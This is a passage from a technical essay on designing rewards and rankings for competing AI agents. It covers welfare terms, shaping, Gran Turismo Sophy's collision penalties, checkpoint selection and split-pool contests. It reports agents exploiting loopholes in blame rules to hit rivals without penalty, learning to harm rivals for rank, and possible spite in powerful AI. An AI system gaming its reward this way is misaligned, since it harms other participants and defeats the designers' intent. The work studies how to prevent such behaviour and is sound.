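An agent with *α* = 0 is selfish, and one with *α* = 1/2 counts both rewards equally. In a Stag Hunt, two players each choose to hunt or forage. Foraging always earns 1, hunting together earns each player 2, and hunting alone earns less than foraging, say −2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner will hunt at least 3/4 of the time. With *α* = 1/2, the threshold drops to 3/8, partly because hunting spares the partner the loss from hunting alone.

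Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's *α* makes joint hunting easier to reach. In their two-player simulations, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. With five players, one prosocial agent helped a great deal at the centre of a star-shaped network but had little influence in a fully connected group. In a game where the laziest player determined everyone's payoff, even making all five agents prosocial didn't produce good coordination.

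These were problems of trust between players who preferred the same outcome, so we can learn little from them about contests for rank. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that with *α* no higher than 1/2, an agent gives up reward only if the total reward rises. This protection fails under placement reward, because an agent's points count only through its rank. A could therefore gain by giving its points to C, even though the total number of points stayed the same.

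Social value orientation is psychologists' term for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists prosocial, altruistic and competitive orientations. A competitive person tries to maximise the difference between their own outcome and others', much as an agent does when its reward is its own score minus its rivals' mean score.

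McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a target angle:

angle = arctan(others' mean reward ÷ own reward),

reward = own reward − *w* × |target angle − angle|.

A selfish agent has a target of 0°, a prosocial agent 45° and an altruistic agent 90°.

The prosocial setting can reward harm. It favours equal rewards, so an agent that is behind can get closer to its target by reducing its rivals' rewards. If A has 23 points and its three rivals average 24.33, destroying 4 of their points in total would lower their average to 23 and meet the target exactly.

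McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, apples stop growing in any patch that the agents strip bare. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. An equality score of 1 means everyone earned the same.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch total | Equality | Cleanup total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
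| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The all-altruist populations earned a lot in total, but a few agents collected most of it while the others worked for them. A competition among such agents would be a poor test of who plays best. The mixed populations shared their rewards more evenly. McKee and colleagues attribute this to the mixture, but they did not train a population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the angle itself may explain some of the improvement.

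Each agent also had a beam that took 50 points from another agent and 1 point from the agent that fired it. The selfish agents fired it often at the start of training but quickly learned to stop. A small penalty for the attacker was enough to remove this kind of harm, even though the reward counted only each agent's own score.

### Envy and guilt

Inequity aversion, an idea from behavioural economics, is a dislike of unequal outcomes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for trained agents. Applied to scores, the reward is

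own score − envy weight × (sum of rivals' leads over the agent) ÷ (*N* − 1) − guilt weight × (sum of the agent's leads over rivals) ÷ (*N* − 1).

The envy half rewards an agent for lowering the score of anyone ahead of it. Suppose A can't gather and can only attack, without penalty, or do nothing. B is 10 points ahead of A, and C is 4 ahead. Removing 7 points from B reduces the sum of these leads from 14 to 7, and removing 7 from C reduces it to 10. Either attack raises A's reward for any positive envy weight.

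When harming a rival means giving something up, gathering has an advantage because it narrows the gap to everyone ahead. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5. With that weight and no guilt, A would still prefer gathering 3 points to any attack. But starting from 23 points, it would give up about 2.7 to make B lose 7 and about 0.6 to make C lose 7. If the aim is to win, C is a bystander, and A would still give up points to harm it, so envy doesn't reliably direct harm at threats.

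Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples, which neither benefited nor harmed the poorer agent. Selfish agents didn't press it, but envious agents did.

Envy can be useful when the richer player is breaking a rule that benefits everyone. In Harvest, a game similar to HarvestPatch, a single envious agent kept the apples growing by fining agents that overharvested. But the fines destroyed a great deal of the group's reward. In a competition, where a high score can come from good play, an envious agent would punish good players too.

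A guilt penalty doesn't stop A's hit on C, although it seems a safer choice for protecting weaker rivals. It counts damage to a rival only once that rival falls behind A. After gathering, A is 4 points ahead of D and behind everyone else. After hitting C, A is 3 points ahead of C and 1 ahead of D. The total is 4 in both cases, so adding a guilt penalty to the placement reward doesn't change A's choice at any weight.

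### Why potential-based shaping cannot remove the incentive

Designers often speed up training with potential-based shaping, which rewards progress along the way. They assign each game state a number, called its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential after each move. If the potential is half the rivals' mean score, A immediately loses 7/6 when it hits C.

The method gives this loss back at the end of the game, when it resets the potential to zero. The payments over the whole game are

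(second potential − first) + (third − second) + … + (0 − last) = −first potential.

Before A's last move, the potential is half of 24.33, or about 12.17. A's total from shaping is therefore −12.17 whether it gathers or attacks, and hitting C still earns 1 more than gathering. If the training algorithm discounts later rewards, the formula discounts the potentials to match, and the shaping rewards cancel in the same way.

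This cancellation is deliberate, because it lets a designer give hints during training without changing which policies are best. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe earlier work that used shaping to help agents reach the better of several equilibria. But to stop the hit on C, a designer needs to change which policy is best.

If the designer leaves out the final reset, A keeps the loss of 7/6 and no longer gains by hitting C. The payments are then an ordinary welfare term, and the guarantee about best policies no longer applies.

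### How much reward agents need to share

An unnecessarily large term makes agents compete less, so it is useful to know the smallest one that works. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that agree in advance to keep a share *s* of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the others.

In one of their games, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gains 1, while a player who cooperates gives the others 3 in total. After sharing, defecting gains the player *s* but costs it 3(1 − *s*)/(*N* − 1) of what the others would have passed back. Cooperation is the better choice, whatever the others do, if

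*s* < 3 ÷ (*N* + 2).

Two players can keep almost 75% of their rewards, four can keep almost 50%, and 20 can keep less than 14%. But if each player's cooperation helps only one other player, players can direct their transfers to the one who affects them and keep almost 75% however many players there are. A competition designer can apply this by giving each agent a stake only in the rivals it can hurt.

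Agents have to share something whose total falls when one harms another. Sharing placement prizes doesn't work, because the four prizes always add up to 6. Suppose each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its prize and splits the rest equally among the other three. When A hits C, A's prize rises by 1 and the other three prizes fall by 1 in total. A gains *s* from its own prize and loses (1 − *s*)/3 from the others, so it still benefits unless *s* is as low as 1/4. At that point all four agents receive the same amount and have no reason to compete. The term must therefore count rivals' scores, not their placement rewards.

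Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the same threshold in agents that learn by trial and error, using three worlds from Melting Pot. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that never recover once they are empty. The agents first learned to maximise their own scores and stripped the patches. The team then made them share more and more of their rewards. Their combined rewards averaged 208 when agents kept 46% for themselves, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. At 29%, a rival's apple added two fifths as much to an agent's reward as one of its own. In Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of the river game, a rival's apple had to count half as much as an agent's own.

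These weights are substantial, but the experiment was deliberately difficult because it started with agents that had already learned selfish habits. Agents that had trained alone learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. This suggests adding a welfare term at the start of training instead of using it to correct selfish habits later. Sharing everything equally worked no better than the smallest sufficient share. In the third world, where selfish agents already did well by cooperating, sharing slightly reduced the total.

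The harm in Commons Harvest came from taking too many apples, which a damage penalty would probably miss. The thresholds don't transfer directly to attacks or to contests for rank, and they are based on five training runs per world.

Willis and colleagues note that self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt an other-regarding term. A designer who trains every agent can impose one, but an entrant in an open contest can leave it out, so the organiser has to deduct the damage penalty from the official score.

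### Whether rivals can push such an agent around

The main objection to adding a welfare term or a damage charge to an agent's own-score reward is that rivals can exploit the agent. Suppose C has just taken 5 points from A and will take 5 more unless A hits back, in which case A would lose 1 point and C would lose 7. Hitting back leaves A 4 points better off than giving in and C 12 points worse off, which lowers the mean score of A's three rivals by 4. If A's reward includes that mean, A hits back if the weight on it is below 1. With a higher weight, A lets C keep stealing, and C can learn to do it again. If A is instead charged for each point of damage it does, it hits back only if the charge is below 4/7 of a point.

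A small term therefore leaves A able to defend itself but may not stop it from stealing. If A's own hit transferred C's 7 points to A, A would earn 4 points more than by gathering. Preventing this theft would take a welfare weight above 12/7 or a charge above 4/7. In this example, any term strong enough to stop A from stealing also stops it from defending itself.

Experiments partly support the objection. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because cooperation in Cleanup needed a large proportion of the group to be guilty. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that an agent does better to be selfish if its partner won't adapt. But neither team froze an agent and trained opponents against it, so we don't know how much more exploitable the terms made the agents.

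In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, consider a similar objection for much more powerful AI. They define spite as wanting, at least in some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. A's hit on C isn't spite in this sense, because A harms C only to finish second. But if training selects whichever agent scores highest, an agent can succeed directly by harming others, and it may come to value the harm itself.

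A spiteful agent would mind conflict less because it would welcome its opponent's losses, so it might fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents will generally try to preserve them. Reducing spite during training might then have a lasting benefit even if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. Their proposals include rewarding agents for benefiting others and selecting them by absolute instead of relative performance.

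They worry that an AI that shares human values could get worse deals if its competitors see it as less spiteful. They expect this effect to be fairly small, because competitors may not know enough about the AI's preferences to respond to them, or may have already committed to a bargaining strategy. They also expect the measures to matter most when developers have failed to align the AI, in which case the AI that becomes easier to exploit probably doesn't share human values anyway. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm, though they aren't confident that it is possible in misaligned AIs.

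This reply is less convincing for an ordinary competition. Opponents that meet an agent repeatedly can learn that it doesn't retaliate, and opponents trained against it have an incentive to learn this. A designer who wants the agent to win will also care whether the term makes it exploitable, so the exploitability test should compare agents trained with and without the term.

### Terms that lapse when a rival attacks

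The designer can let an agent defend itself by suspending the term after an attack. For example, the designer could charge A only for net damage, which is the damage A has done to a rival minus the damage that rival has done to A. After C takes 5 points from A, A's 7-point response counts as only 2 points of damage, so A hits back if the charge is below 2. Any charge between 4/7 and 2 stops A from stealing but still lets it defend itself, which no unconditional charge could do in this example.

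Cancelling the charge completely after any attack would be a mistake. Under placement reward, A would benefit if C bumped into it, because A could then knock C down a place without being charged. A might learn to provoke small attacks. Two agents that collided by accident could also keep retaliating, with each hit cancelling the charge for the next. Counting net damage limits both problems, because A is exempt only until it has done as much damage as it suffered.

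The designer can also suspend a welfare term for an attacker by no longer counting the attacker's score. As with cancelling the charge, A could then take any amount from the attacker, so the designer would have to restore the term after a fixed time or once A had recovered its losses.

Both versions depend on identifying the attacker. This is difficult if C blocks A's path without touching A, or if two agents collide and both were careless. Willis and colleagues point out that it can be hard to detect when an opponent is failing to cooperate, and that selfish agents may use punishment against cooperators. An unconditional term doesn't require assigning blame, so it is a reasonable choice when agents have few ways to attack each other.

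None of these experiments compared an unconditional term with one that lapses after an attack. The closest evidence is about conditional behaviour. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend considering conditional cooperation in social dilemmas, and Piche and colleagues found that opponents learned to cooperate with agents trained to punish greed. Those agents learned when to retaliate, which isn't the same as having a reward that changes.

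Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish bad behaviour without wanting to hurt the offender as an end in itself. A lapsing charge fits this aim better than envy does, because it lowers the penalty for retaliation without adding a reward for it. A therefore retaliates only when doing so protects its own score.

They also warn that training may fail to correct punishments that are too harsh. If the threat of severe retaliation keeps every agent peaceful, the retaliation never happens during training, so the agent is never penalised for it. Training should therefore include some opponents that attack occasionally, so that the agent has to retaliate and incurs the penalty when it goes too far.

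## A worked case from car racing

Gran Turismo Sophy is an AI driver that Sony AI developed for Gran Turismo, a realistic PlayStation racing game. In October 2021, four copies of Sophy beat a team of four of the world's best players. Sophy's reward combines a term for the distance it covers, a term that compares it with nearby cars, and penalties for hitting them. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward and what happened when parts of it were removed.

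### Following instead of passing

The team began by rewarding the agent, ten times a second, for each metre it had advanced along the centre line of the track. The agent received no progress reward while off the track, and it received penalties for leaving the track, touching a wall or skidding.

This worked well for a car driving alone. Within a day or two of training, the agent was faster than 95% of the human players in a large set of recorded lap times. After at least nine more days, its lap times were superhuman on all three tracks.

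In traffic, however, the agent learned to follow any opponent that was fast enough, because following earned large rewards without risking a crash. Suppose a successful pass would put the agent 10 metres further along than following would, and a crash would set it back 300 metres. Passing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below 10/310, or about 3%.

### Rewarding ground gained on nearby cars

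The team then added a passing bonus:

passing bonus = sum over nearby opponents of (gap before the step − gap after the step).

The gap is the opponent's distance ahead of the agent in metres, and is negative if the opponent is behind. An opponent counts as nearby if it is no more than 20 metres behind the agent or 40 metres ahead, before or after the step. The agent earns 2 for closing from 12 metres behind a car to 10, and another 2 for later extending its lead over that car from 10 metres to 12.

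The bonus is symmetric, so the agent loses as much when an opponent gains ground as it earns when it gains ground itself. This encourages the agent to defend its position. It also prevents the agent from building up bonuses by repeatedly letting a car through and passing it again, because the losses and gains cancel out.

Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) reused the bonus for a later agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*. They gave it a weight of 3 per metre, compared with 1 for progress. Moving from 5 metres behind an opponent to 5 metres ahead therefore adds 30 to the reward, bringing the total for the successful pass in the example to 40. A crash loses the agent 300 in progress and about 105 in bonus as the opponent drives out of range. Attempting the pass now increases expected reward if the chance of a crash is below 40/445, or 9%.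 The bonus makes the agent more willing to race, but also to risk a crash that could take out the other car.

To test the bonus, Wurman and colleagues trained agents without it and raced teams of four against four copies of a slightly less competitive Sophy. First to last place earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so a team could score between 10 and 29, and 19.5 was a tie.

| Training | Team score |
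|---|---|
| Full training | 19.73 |
| Without scripted opponents in passing practice | 19.41 |
| Without practice at passing in a slipstream | 18.57 |
| Without that practice, and without balancing the types of practice in the training data | 16.73 |
| Without the passing bonus | 14.88 |

Removing the bonus lowered the team score by almost 5 points, more than any other change in this test. This is good evidence that rewarding progress alone produces weaker racers against fast opponents. But the results include only team scores, so they don't show whether the bonus also led to more collisions.

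The bonus also gives the agent a reason to slow other cars down, because a metre lost by an opponent changes the gap as much as a metre gained by the agent. A metre gained by the agent counts against every car in range, as it does under the distance rule for choosing threats, and here it also earns the progress reward. The table uses the weights from Lee and colleagues.

| Opponents in range | Value of one metre gained | Value of one metre lost by one opponent | Metres the agent would give up to cost that opponent one metre |
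|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 13 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 22 | 3 | 0.14 |

The harm incentive is therefore strongest when the agent is alone with one other car. It is zero for cars out of range, which limits how much the agent can gain by ruining someone's race. Within range, though, the bonus is the same for every car, so a last-place car the agent is about to lap counts as much as the race leader, although only the leader is a threat.

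### Penalties that made the agent timid

In real races, officials called stewards review incidents and penalise drivers for causing them. They accept some light contact, and they consider who caused it and what happened next. The agent received a signal from the game when it touched another car, but no signal for whether the contact deserved a penalty.

In the first tests against expert players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, the reward penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the agent sometimes braked too early behind other cars or gave way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove on alone.

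An agent like this harms no one, but it is useless as a competitor. It is also easy to exploit, because an opponent that learns that it avoids contact can drive at it.

### Blame rules and their loopholes

The obvious remedy was to penalise the agent only for collisions it caused. The team considered training a program to recognise who was at fault, but didn't have enough labelled examples, so they wrote rules by hand, based on the examples they had and conversations with stewards.

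Every version of the blame rule had loopholes that let the agent hit opponents without being penalised. For example, a rule that always blamed the car behind would let an agent cut in front of an opponent and be hit without a penalty. The more precisely the team tried to assign blame, the more loopholes there were. Wurman and colleagues report that stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive.

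The problem became urgent just over a week before the first public race, in July 2021. In an internal test, the agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively when they tried to pass. The testers warned that these agents would be thrown out of the real event.

In the remaining week, the team changed to a small penalty for any collision plus larger ones for the worst kinds.

| Penalty | When it applies | Size before weighting |
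|---|---|---|
| Any collision | The agent touches another car, whoever is at fault | 1 |
| Rear-end | The agent hits a car in front | Square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | The agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a curve without having been hit from behind | 1 |

The unsporting penalty applied only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track that hosts the Le Mans 24-hour race. The team had found that simply raising the penalty for any collision made the agent very timid on this track.

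The small penalty closes the loopholes because every collision is now penalized. The larger penalties discourage the collisions most likely to be the agent's fault, without making it avoid every nearby car. This is a practical compromise for any designer who can detect harm but can't reliably assign blame.

To check that the penalties were necessary, Wurman and colleagues first removed the small penalty for any collision, then removed all the collision penalties. The agents became notably more aggressive with each step, and test drivers and stewards judged both versions much too unsportsmanlike. The small penalty was therefore needed even when the agents kept the penalties for rear-end and unsporting collisions.

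The right sizes for the passing bonus and contact penalty are hard to calculate. In Lee and colleagues' version, a tenth of a second of contact subtracts 6 from the agent's reward, plus an amount that depends on the difference in speed. Gaining 2 metres on one opponent adds 6. If a light touch makes a car alongside drop 20 metres back, the passing bonus is 60, so the push still increases the agent's reward unless it also slows the agent. A penalty large enough to deter every such push could make the agent timid again. Sophy's designers tuned their weights by hand and used test races to find the balance.

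These penalties also cover only harm that involves contact. Wurman and colleagues saw Sophy block opponents and disrupt a following car's draft, the reduced air resistance that helps it go faster. Both moves can be good racing, but an agent that slowed a bystander this way would receive no penalty, and a count of collisions would miss the harm. A replacement test could detect it by using an equally fast car trained only for progress as the reference.

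### Opponents that teach bad habits

An agent can also drive aggressively because it has never trained against opponents like the ones it will race. Self-play was not enough for Sophy because people often brake slightly earlier for a corner than Sophy does. An agent trained only against copies of itself isn't prepared for this, so it runs into the back of the human's car and gets the penalty.

The team therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers. To test this choice, they trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them on Sarthe against the version of Sophy that had competed in October.

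| Training opponents | Result against the October Sophy |
|---|---|
| Built-in drivers only | Middling team scores and many questionable collisions |
| Agents prone to causing accidents | Uncompetitive, because they avoided other cars |
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents | Best team scores and fewest questionable collisions |

The built-in drivers behaved too uniformly to prepare an agent for other opponents. Agents that raced the accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away. Sony AI compares this to learned helplessness.

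All three groups of agents had the same reward, so a designer has to consider the training opponents when judging a collision penalty. The penalty for any collision had made the earliest agents timid, but a small one worked later. Sony AI attributes this to better opponents and to Sophy's greater skill at driving close to other cars. An agent that can race side by side without touching incurs the penalty less often, so it has less reason to keep its distance.

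The questionable collisions are those that might have earned a penalty, and not all of them would have been the tested agent's fault.

### Two races against people

Each public event had three races between four copies of Sophy and four human players. The teams scored points for finishing places as in the test above, with double points on Sarthe.

| | July 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophy's points | 70 | 104 |
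| Human team's points | 86 | 52 |
| Contact penalties for Sophy | Two penalties and one warning | Two penalties on Sarthe |
| Contact penalties for the humans | One penalty | One penalty and two warnings on Sarthe |

Sophy finished first in two of the three July races, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). It would have won the title if only wins had counted. The humans won on points because lower places also earned points and the last race, where Sophy did badly, counted double.

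Before October, the team enlarged Sophy's neural network, improved its training and opponents, and made small changes to the reward. Sophy then took the top two places in all three races. Because these changes came together, we can't say how much the reward contributed. The number of contact penalties hardly changed, but there were too few incidents to tell whether Sophy was driving more cleanly.

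The way the team chose which agents to race also mattered. Training produced thousands of saved policies, and even late in training a new version might be slightly better at one skill and slightly worse at another. The team narrowed them down in stages:

1. They discarded any policy if another did at least as well on lap time, collisions and staying on the track, and better on at least one of them.
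2. They tested the remaining policies on overall racing and on particular skills, such as starting and using the slipstream. A committee then reviewed the results, plots and videos.
3. The most promising policies raced each other in pairs. The team compared their placement points and collisions, and picked those that seemed likely to win with few penalties.
4. Test drivers raced the finalists and reported how they behaved.

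Finishing places thus helped decide which policy to use, although they did not directly affect its reward. People could also reject behaviour that the penalties had missed.

The start at Sarthe needed its own policy because eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight series of bends, and races with human drivers always involved some bumping there. The team tried many variations of the reward before finding a policy that started acceptably without losing too many places. In the October race, Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The Sophy car in first place still collided with a human driver in the opening bends, slid off the track and fell to last, but it recovered and won.

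In a friendly rematch, Sophy used the starting policy throughout, and the results were similar. So the gentler policy may not have hurt Sophy's performance much, though a single race isn't much evidence.

### Later racing rewards

Lee and colleagues wanted an agent that could race using only a camera view and sensors on its own car. They kept Sophy's passing bonus and penalized contact by a fixed amount plus an amount that grew with the difference in speed. Their agent consistently won after starting last against 19 built-in drivers. From each training run, they considered only versions that spent less time in contact with other cars than a human champion had in his worst race, and chose the one with the largest winning margin.

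On Sarthe, the chosen agents still spent more time in contact than the champion usually did. The researchers attribute this mostly to chance differences at the crowded first corner. The limit was also generous, because the agent only had to do better than the champion's worst race. A designer who wants typical behaviour to be as clean as a person's should set the limit by that person's average. Lee and colleagues raced only against built-in drivers, so we don't know how their agent would treat human opponents.

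In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rewards. They asked for an agent that would win while obeying racing rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the system wrote ten rewards and trained agents with five of them. A model that could process video then chose the best agent, and a person commented on its driving to guide the next round.

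To evaluate the final agents, the team started them in last place against 19 built-in drivers. If an agent spent too long touching other cars or off the track, the team counted its result as last place. The time limits were the worst values from five Sophy agents.

| Method | Runs within both limits | Runs with a better average place than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
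| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments seem to have mattered most for keeping the agents within the limits. Ma and colleagues point out that the comparison slightly favours Sophy, because no Sophy agent could fail limits set by Sophy itself. The limits are also a poor measure of smaller harms, since an agent just inside them counts the same as one that never touches anyone.

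All 200 rewards from the full system included a term to discourage collisions, and 58.5% included one for moving up in rank. Ma and colleagues also adjusted the weights of two of the weaker rewards until they matched the best reward almost perfectly on a set of recorded driving. After retraining, one of the two produced better finishing places but more collisions. Rewards that match on recorded driving can still lead to different behaviour after training, so a designer has to retrain and measure harm again after changing the weights.

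By this time, Sophy's own reward again included a penalty based on fault, but the team no longer relied on that alone and also included a fixed penalty for any collision.

Setting weights by hand is slow even in simpler tasks. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Some saw a score for how well their reward agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of recorded landings. Agents trained with their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Even with the score, practitioners changed the weights 44 times on average. The researchers then had a program learn rewards directly from people's preferences, and in Gran Turismo this produced more distinct driving styles than the usual learning method.

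In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) trained agents for real cars about a tenth of normal size. Their first agents earned a bonus for overtaking but drove badly when there was no car directly ahead. The team removed the bonus and rewarded progress, with less reward for driving close to obstacles or steering sharply and a penalty of 25 for a crash.

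The agent trained among other cars learned to overtake without being rewarded for it. On a real track, it passed a slower car in 87% of attempts, compared with 56% for an agent trained alone. In simulation, where every attempt ended in a pass or a crash, it crashed in 12% of attempts, compared with 45% for the agent trained alone. Training among opponents reduced by-product harm in this case, as it did for racing drones.

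This result is consistent with the experience with Sophy. The opponents in Steiner and colleagues' tests had lower top speeds than the learning car, so following them meant losing progress, and the progress reward alone gave the car a reason to pass. Sophy's team needed the passing bonus because Sophy's opponents could be nearly as fast as Sophy. If the opponents are slow, a designer should therefore try the progress reward alone first, and add a passing bonus if the agent follows instead of passing.

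Sophy's reward never included finishing place, but more recent racing rewards include position directly. *Autonomous overtaking trajectory optimization using reinforcement learning and opponent pose estimation* (2026) describes an agent for two-car races that earns 1 for being ahead and −1 for being behind, with values in between when the cars are close. Geles and colleagues rewarded their drones for race position and penalised them for flying too close to one another. Both rewards also penalise collisions. None of these projects tested what cars or drones would do to each other if the reward depended only on finishing place.

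## Using rank only for evaluation

A designer can also train agents on a reward that ignores rank, then calculate their finishing places afterwards and use them only for reporting. In the four-player example, if A is trained on its own score, it gathers and finishes third. The designer records this result but doesn't use it in training, so A has no reason to hit C to take second place.

Using rank only for evaluation keeps much of what makes it useful, since places are easy to read and cancel out luck that all the players share. But people rarely compute a ranking without acting on it. Once they use it to decide which agent to keep or which developer to pay, rank is an incentive again.

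### How rank becomes an incentive again

Training produces many saved versions of an agent, called checkpoints, and the designer has to choose one. Choosing by average place, as Sophy's team partly did, favours checkpoints that gain places by harming rivals. Suppose there are 100 checkpoints, and the harm they do has a correlation of 0.3 with how well they place. If both are normally distributed, the best-placed checkpoint will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average at placing, and so about 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations more harmful than average. With 1,000 checkpoints, it will be nearly 1 standard deviation more harmful. To check for this, the designer can also select the checkpoint with the best own score, then compare how much harm the two agents do in new matches. If the second agent places nearly as well and does less harm, it is the better choice.

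Population-based training repeats this selection many times. The program trains many agents at once and periodically replaces the weakest with slightly altered copies of the strongest. If it judges strength by place, small differences in harm can add up over generations. The copies may also inherit altered reward weights. A racing agent with a slightly lower penalty for contact may push past more cars and place higher, so the program copies it, and the penalty shrinks without any designer choosing to lower it. Keeping such weights fixed is safer. Designers can test for the effect of rank by running a second population, selected by each agent's own score against fixed outside opponents, and plotting harm by generation in both. If harm rises only in the first population, selection by rank is the likely cause.

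In an open contest, developers choose the training reward, so a developer who wants the prize for first place can train an agent for rank whatever the organiser recommends. The prize can be attention rather than money. In the Cooperative AI Foundation piece, Oesterheld notes that the political scientist Robert Axelrod paid nothing to the winner of his Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments but gave the top strategies much attention in his book. A public leaderboard also gives attention to the top entrants. An organiser can check how much harm affected the ranking by adding recorded damage back to the victims' scores and ranking the entrants again. A large change in the order suggests that harm decided the contest.

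A language model can respond to rank without being trained to, because the designer may tell it that only the highest-ranked agents will continue. The designer can check for this effect by running the same task without that statement.

### Ranking agents that never play each other

Oesterheld proposes a way to keep prizes for rank without rewarding harm, here called a split pool. For a two-player game, it works as follows:

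1. The organiser divides the entrants at random into two groups, say red and blue.
2. Every red entrant plays every blue entrant, and nobody plays within their own group.
3. The organiser adds up the points each entrant earned.
4. The organiser ranks the reds against the reds and the blues against the blues, which gives two winners.

A red entrant's place depends on its own points and those of the other reds, whose scores it can't lower because it never meets them. It can lower a blue opponent's score, but that score doesn't affect its place.

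Four-player matches need four groups, with one entrant from each in every match. With only two groups, if A is red and B, C and D are blue, the three blues play each other and also compete for places in the same ranking. Suppose A's group also contains E, F and G, who score 25, 22 and 18 in separate matches.

| A's move | A's points | Order within A's group | A's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather 3 | 23 | E, A, F, G | second |
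| Take 7 from B, C or D | 20 | E, F, A, G | third |

A gathers. Its harm incentive is zero for B, C and D, because destroying their points does nothing to E, F or G.

The organiser has to prevent effects that carry over between matches. If C remembers A's attack and plays more aggressively against F in the next match, A can hurt F, a rival in its own group, by attacking C. Entrants should start every match with no memory of earlier ones. A developer with entries in different groups could also have one give its points to the other. Placing both entries in the same group prevents this, because members of a group never play each other.

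Splitting the pool removes only the reward for a rival's low score. An agent that gains points by driving C out of a shared patch will still do so, and an agent that needs first place to win a prize still has a reason to gamble.

### When the split is worth its cost

With 40 entrants, each would normally meet 39 opponents. Oesterheld gives the number after a split as 19, but an even split leaves 20 in the other group (19 is the number of others in an entrant's own group). If luck is independent across opponents, having fewer of them makes an entrant's average score about 40% noisier, since √(39/20) ≈ 1.4. The ranking is affected somewhat less, because everyone in a group faces the same 20 opponents, and an unusually weak set raises all their scores without necessarily changing their order. The ranking can still be affected by chance if those opponents' styles happen to suit one entrant better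 than another.

Running several random splits would let entrants meet more opponents, but the organiser must then award prizes separately for each split. If the organiser instead averages each entrant's places across splits and ranks everyone on the average, A again gains by hitting C, because C's poor place in one split worsens C's average.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how strongly an ordinary round robin would encourage harm. Take Oesterheld's example of a hidden action that removes 100 points from an opponent. If A uses it in all 39 matches, every rival's total falls by 100. If each use also loses A *e* points, A's own total falls by 39*e*. A therefore gains on everyone as long as

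*e* < 100 ÷ 39 ≈ 2.6.

The limit is 25 with five entrants and 100 with two. A larger field makes harm less attractive when inflicting it also sets A back, as Oesterheld expects. Harm that doesn't set A back still benefits A in a field of any size, because A can inflict it on every opponent.

He also points out an exception. If only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place and can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum, however many others take part. A would then give up almost 100 points in that match to make its rival lose 100. Hiding the entrants' names would help a little, though an agent may still recognise a rival from its play.

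The incentive to harm rivals is strongest in small contests, but small contests also suffer most from losing opponents. With ten entrants, the split cuts each entrant's opponents from nine to five, which makes the results noisier. The extra noise is worth accepting in a game where entrants can harm a rival at little loss to themselves, but an ordinary round robin is probably good enough for a simple Prisoner's Dilemma.

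### When outsiders combine the rankings

Outsiders can undo the split by ranking the entrants themselves. Oesterheld warns that if the organiser publishes the entries, anyone can run them in a full round robin and publish a different ranking. If the organiser publishes only the scores, readers may treat the higher-scoring of the two winners as the real champion. This comparison is poor when there are few entrants, because the winners faced different opponents, but it becomes more valid as the groups grow. If either ranking carries prestige, entrants again have a reason to harm the opponents they meet.

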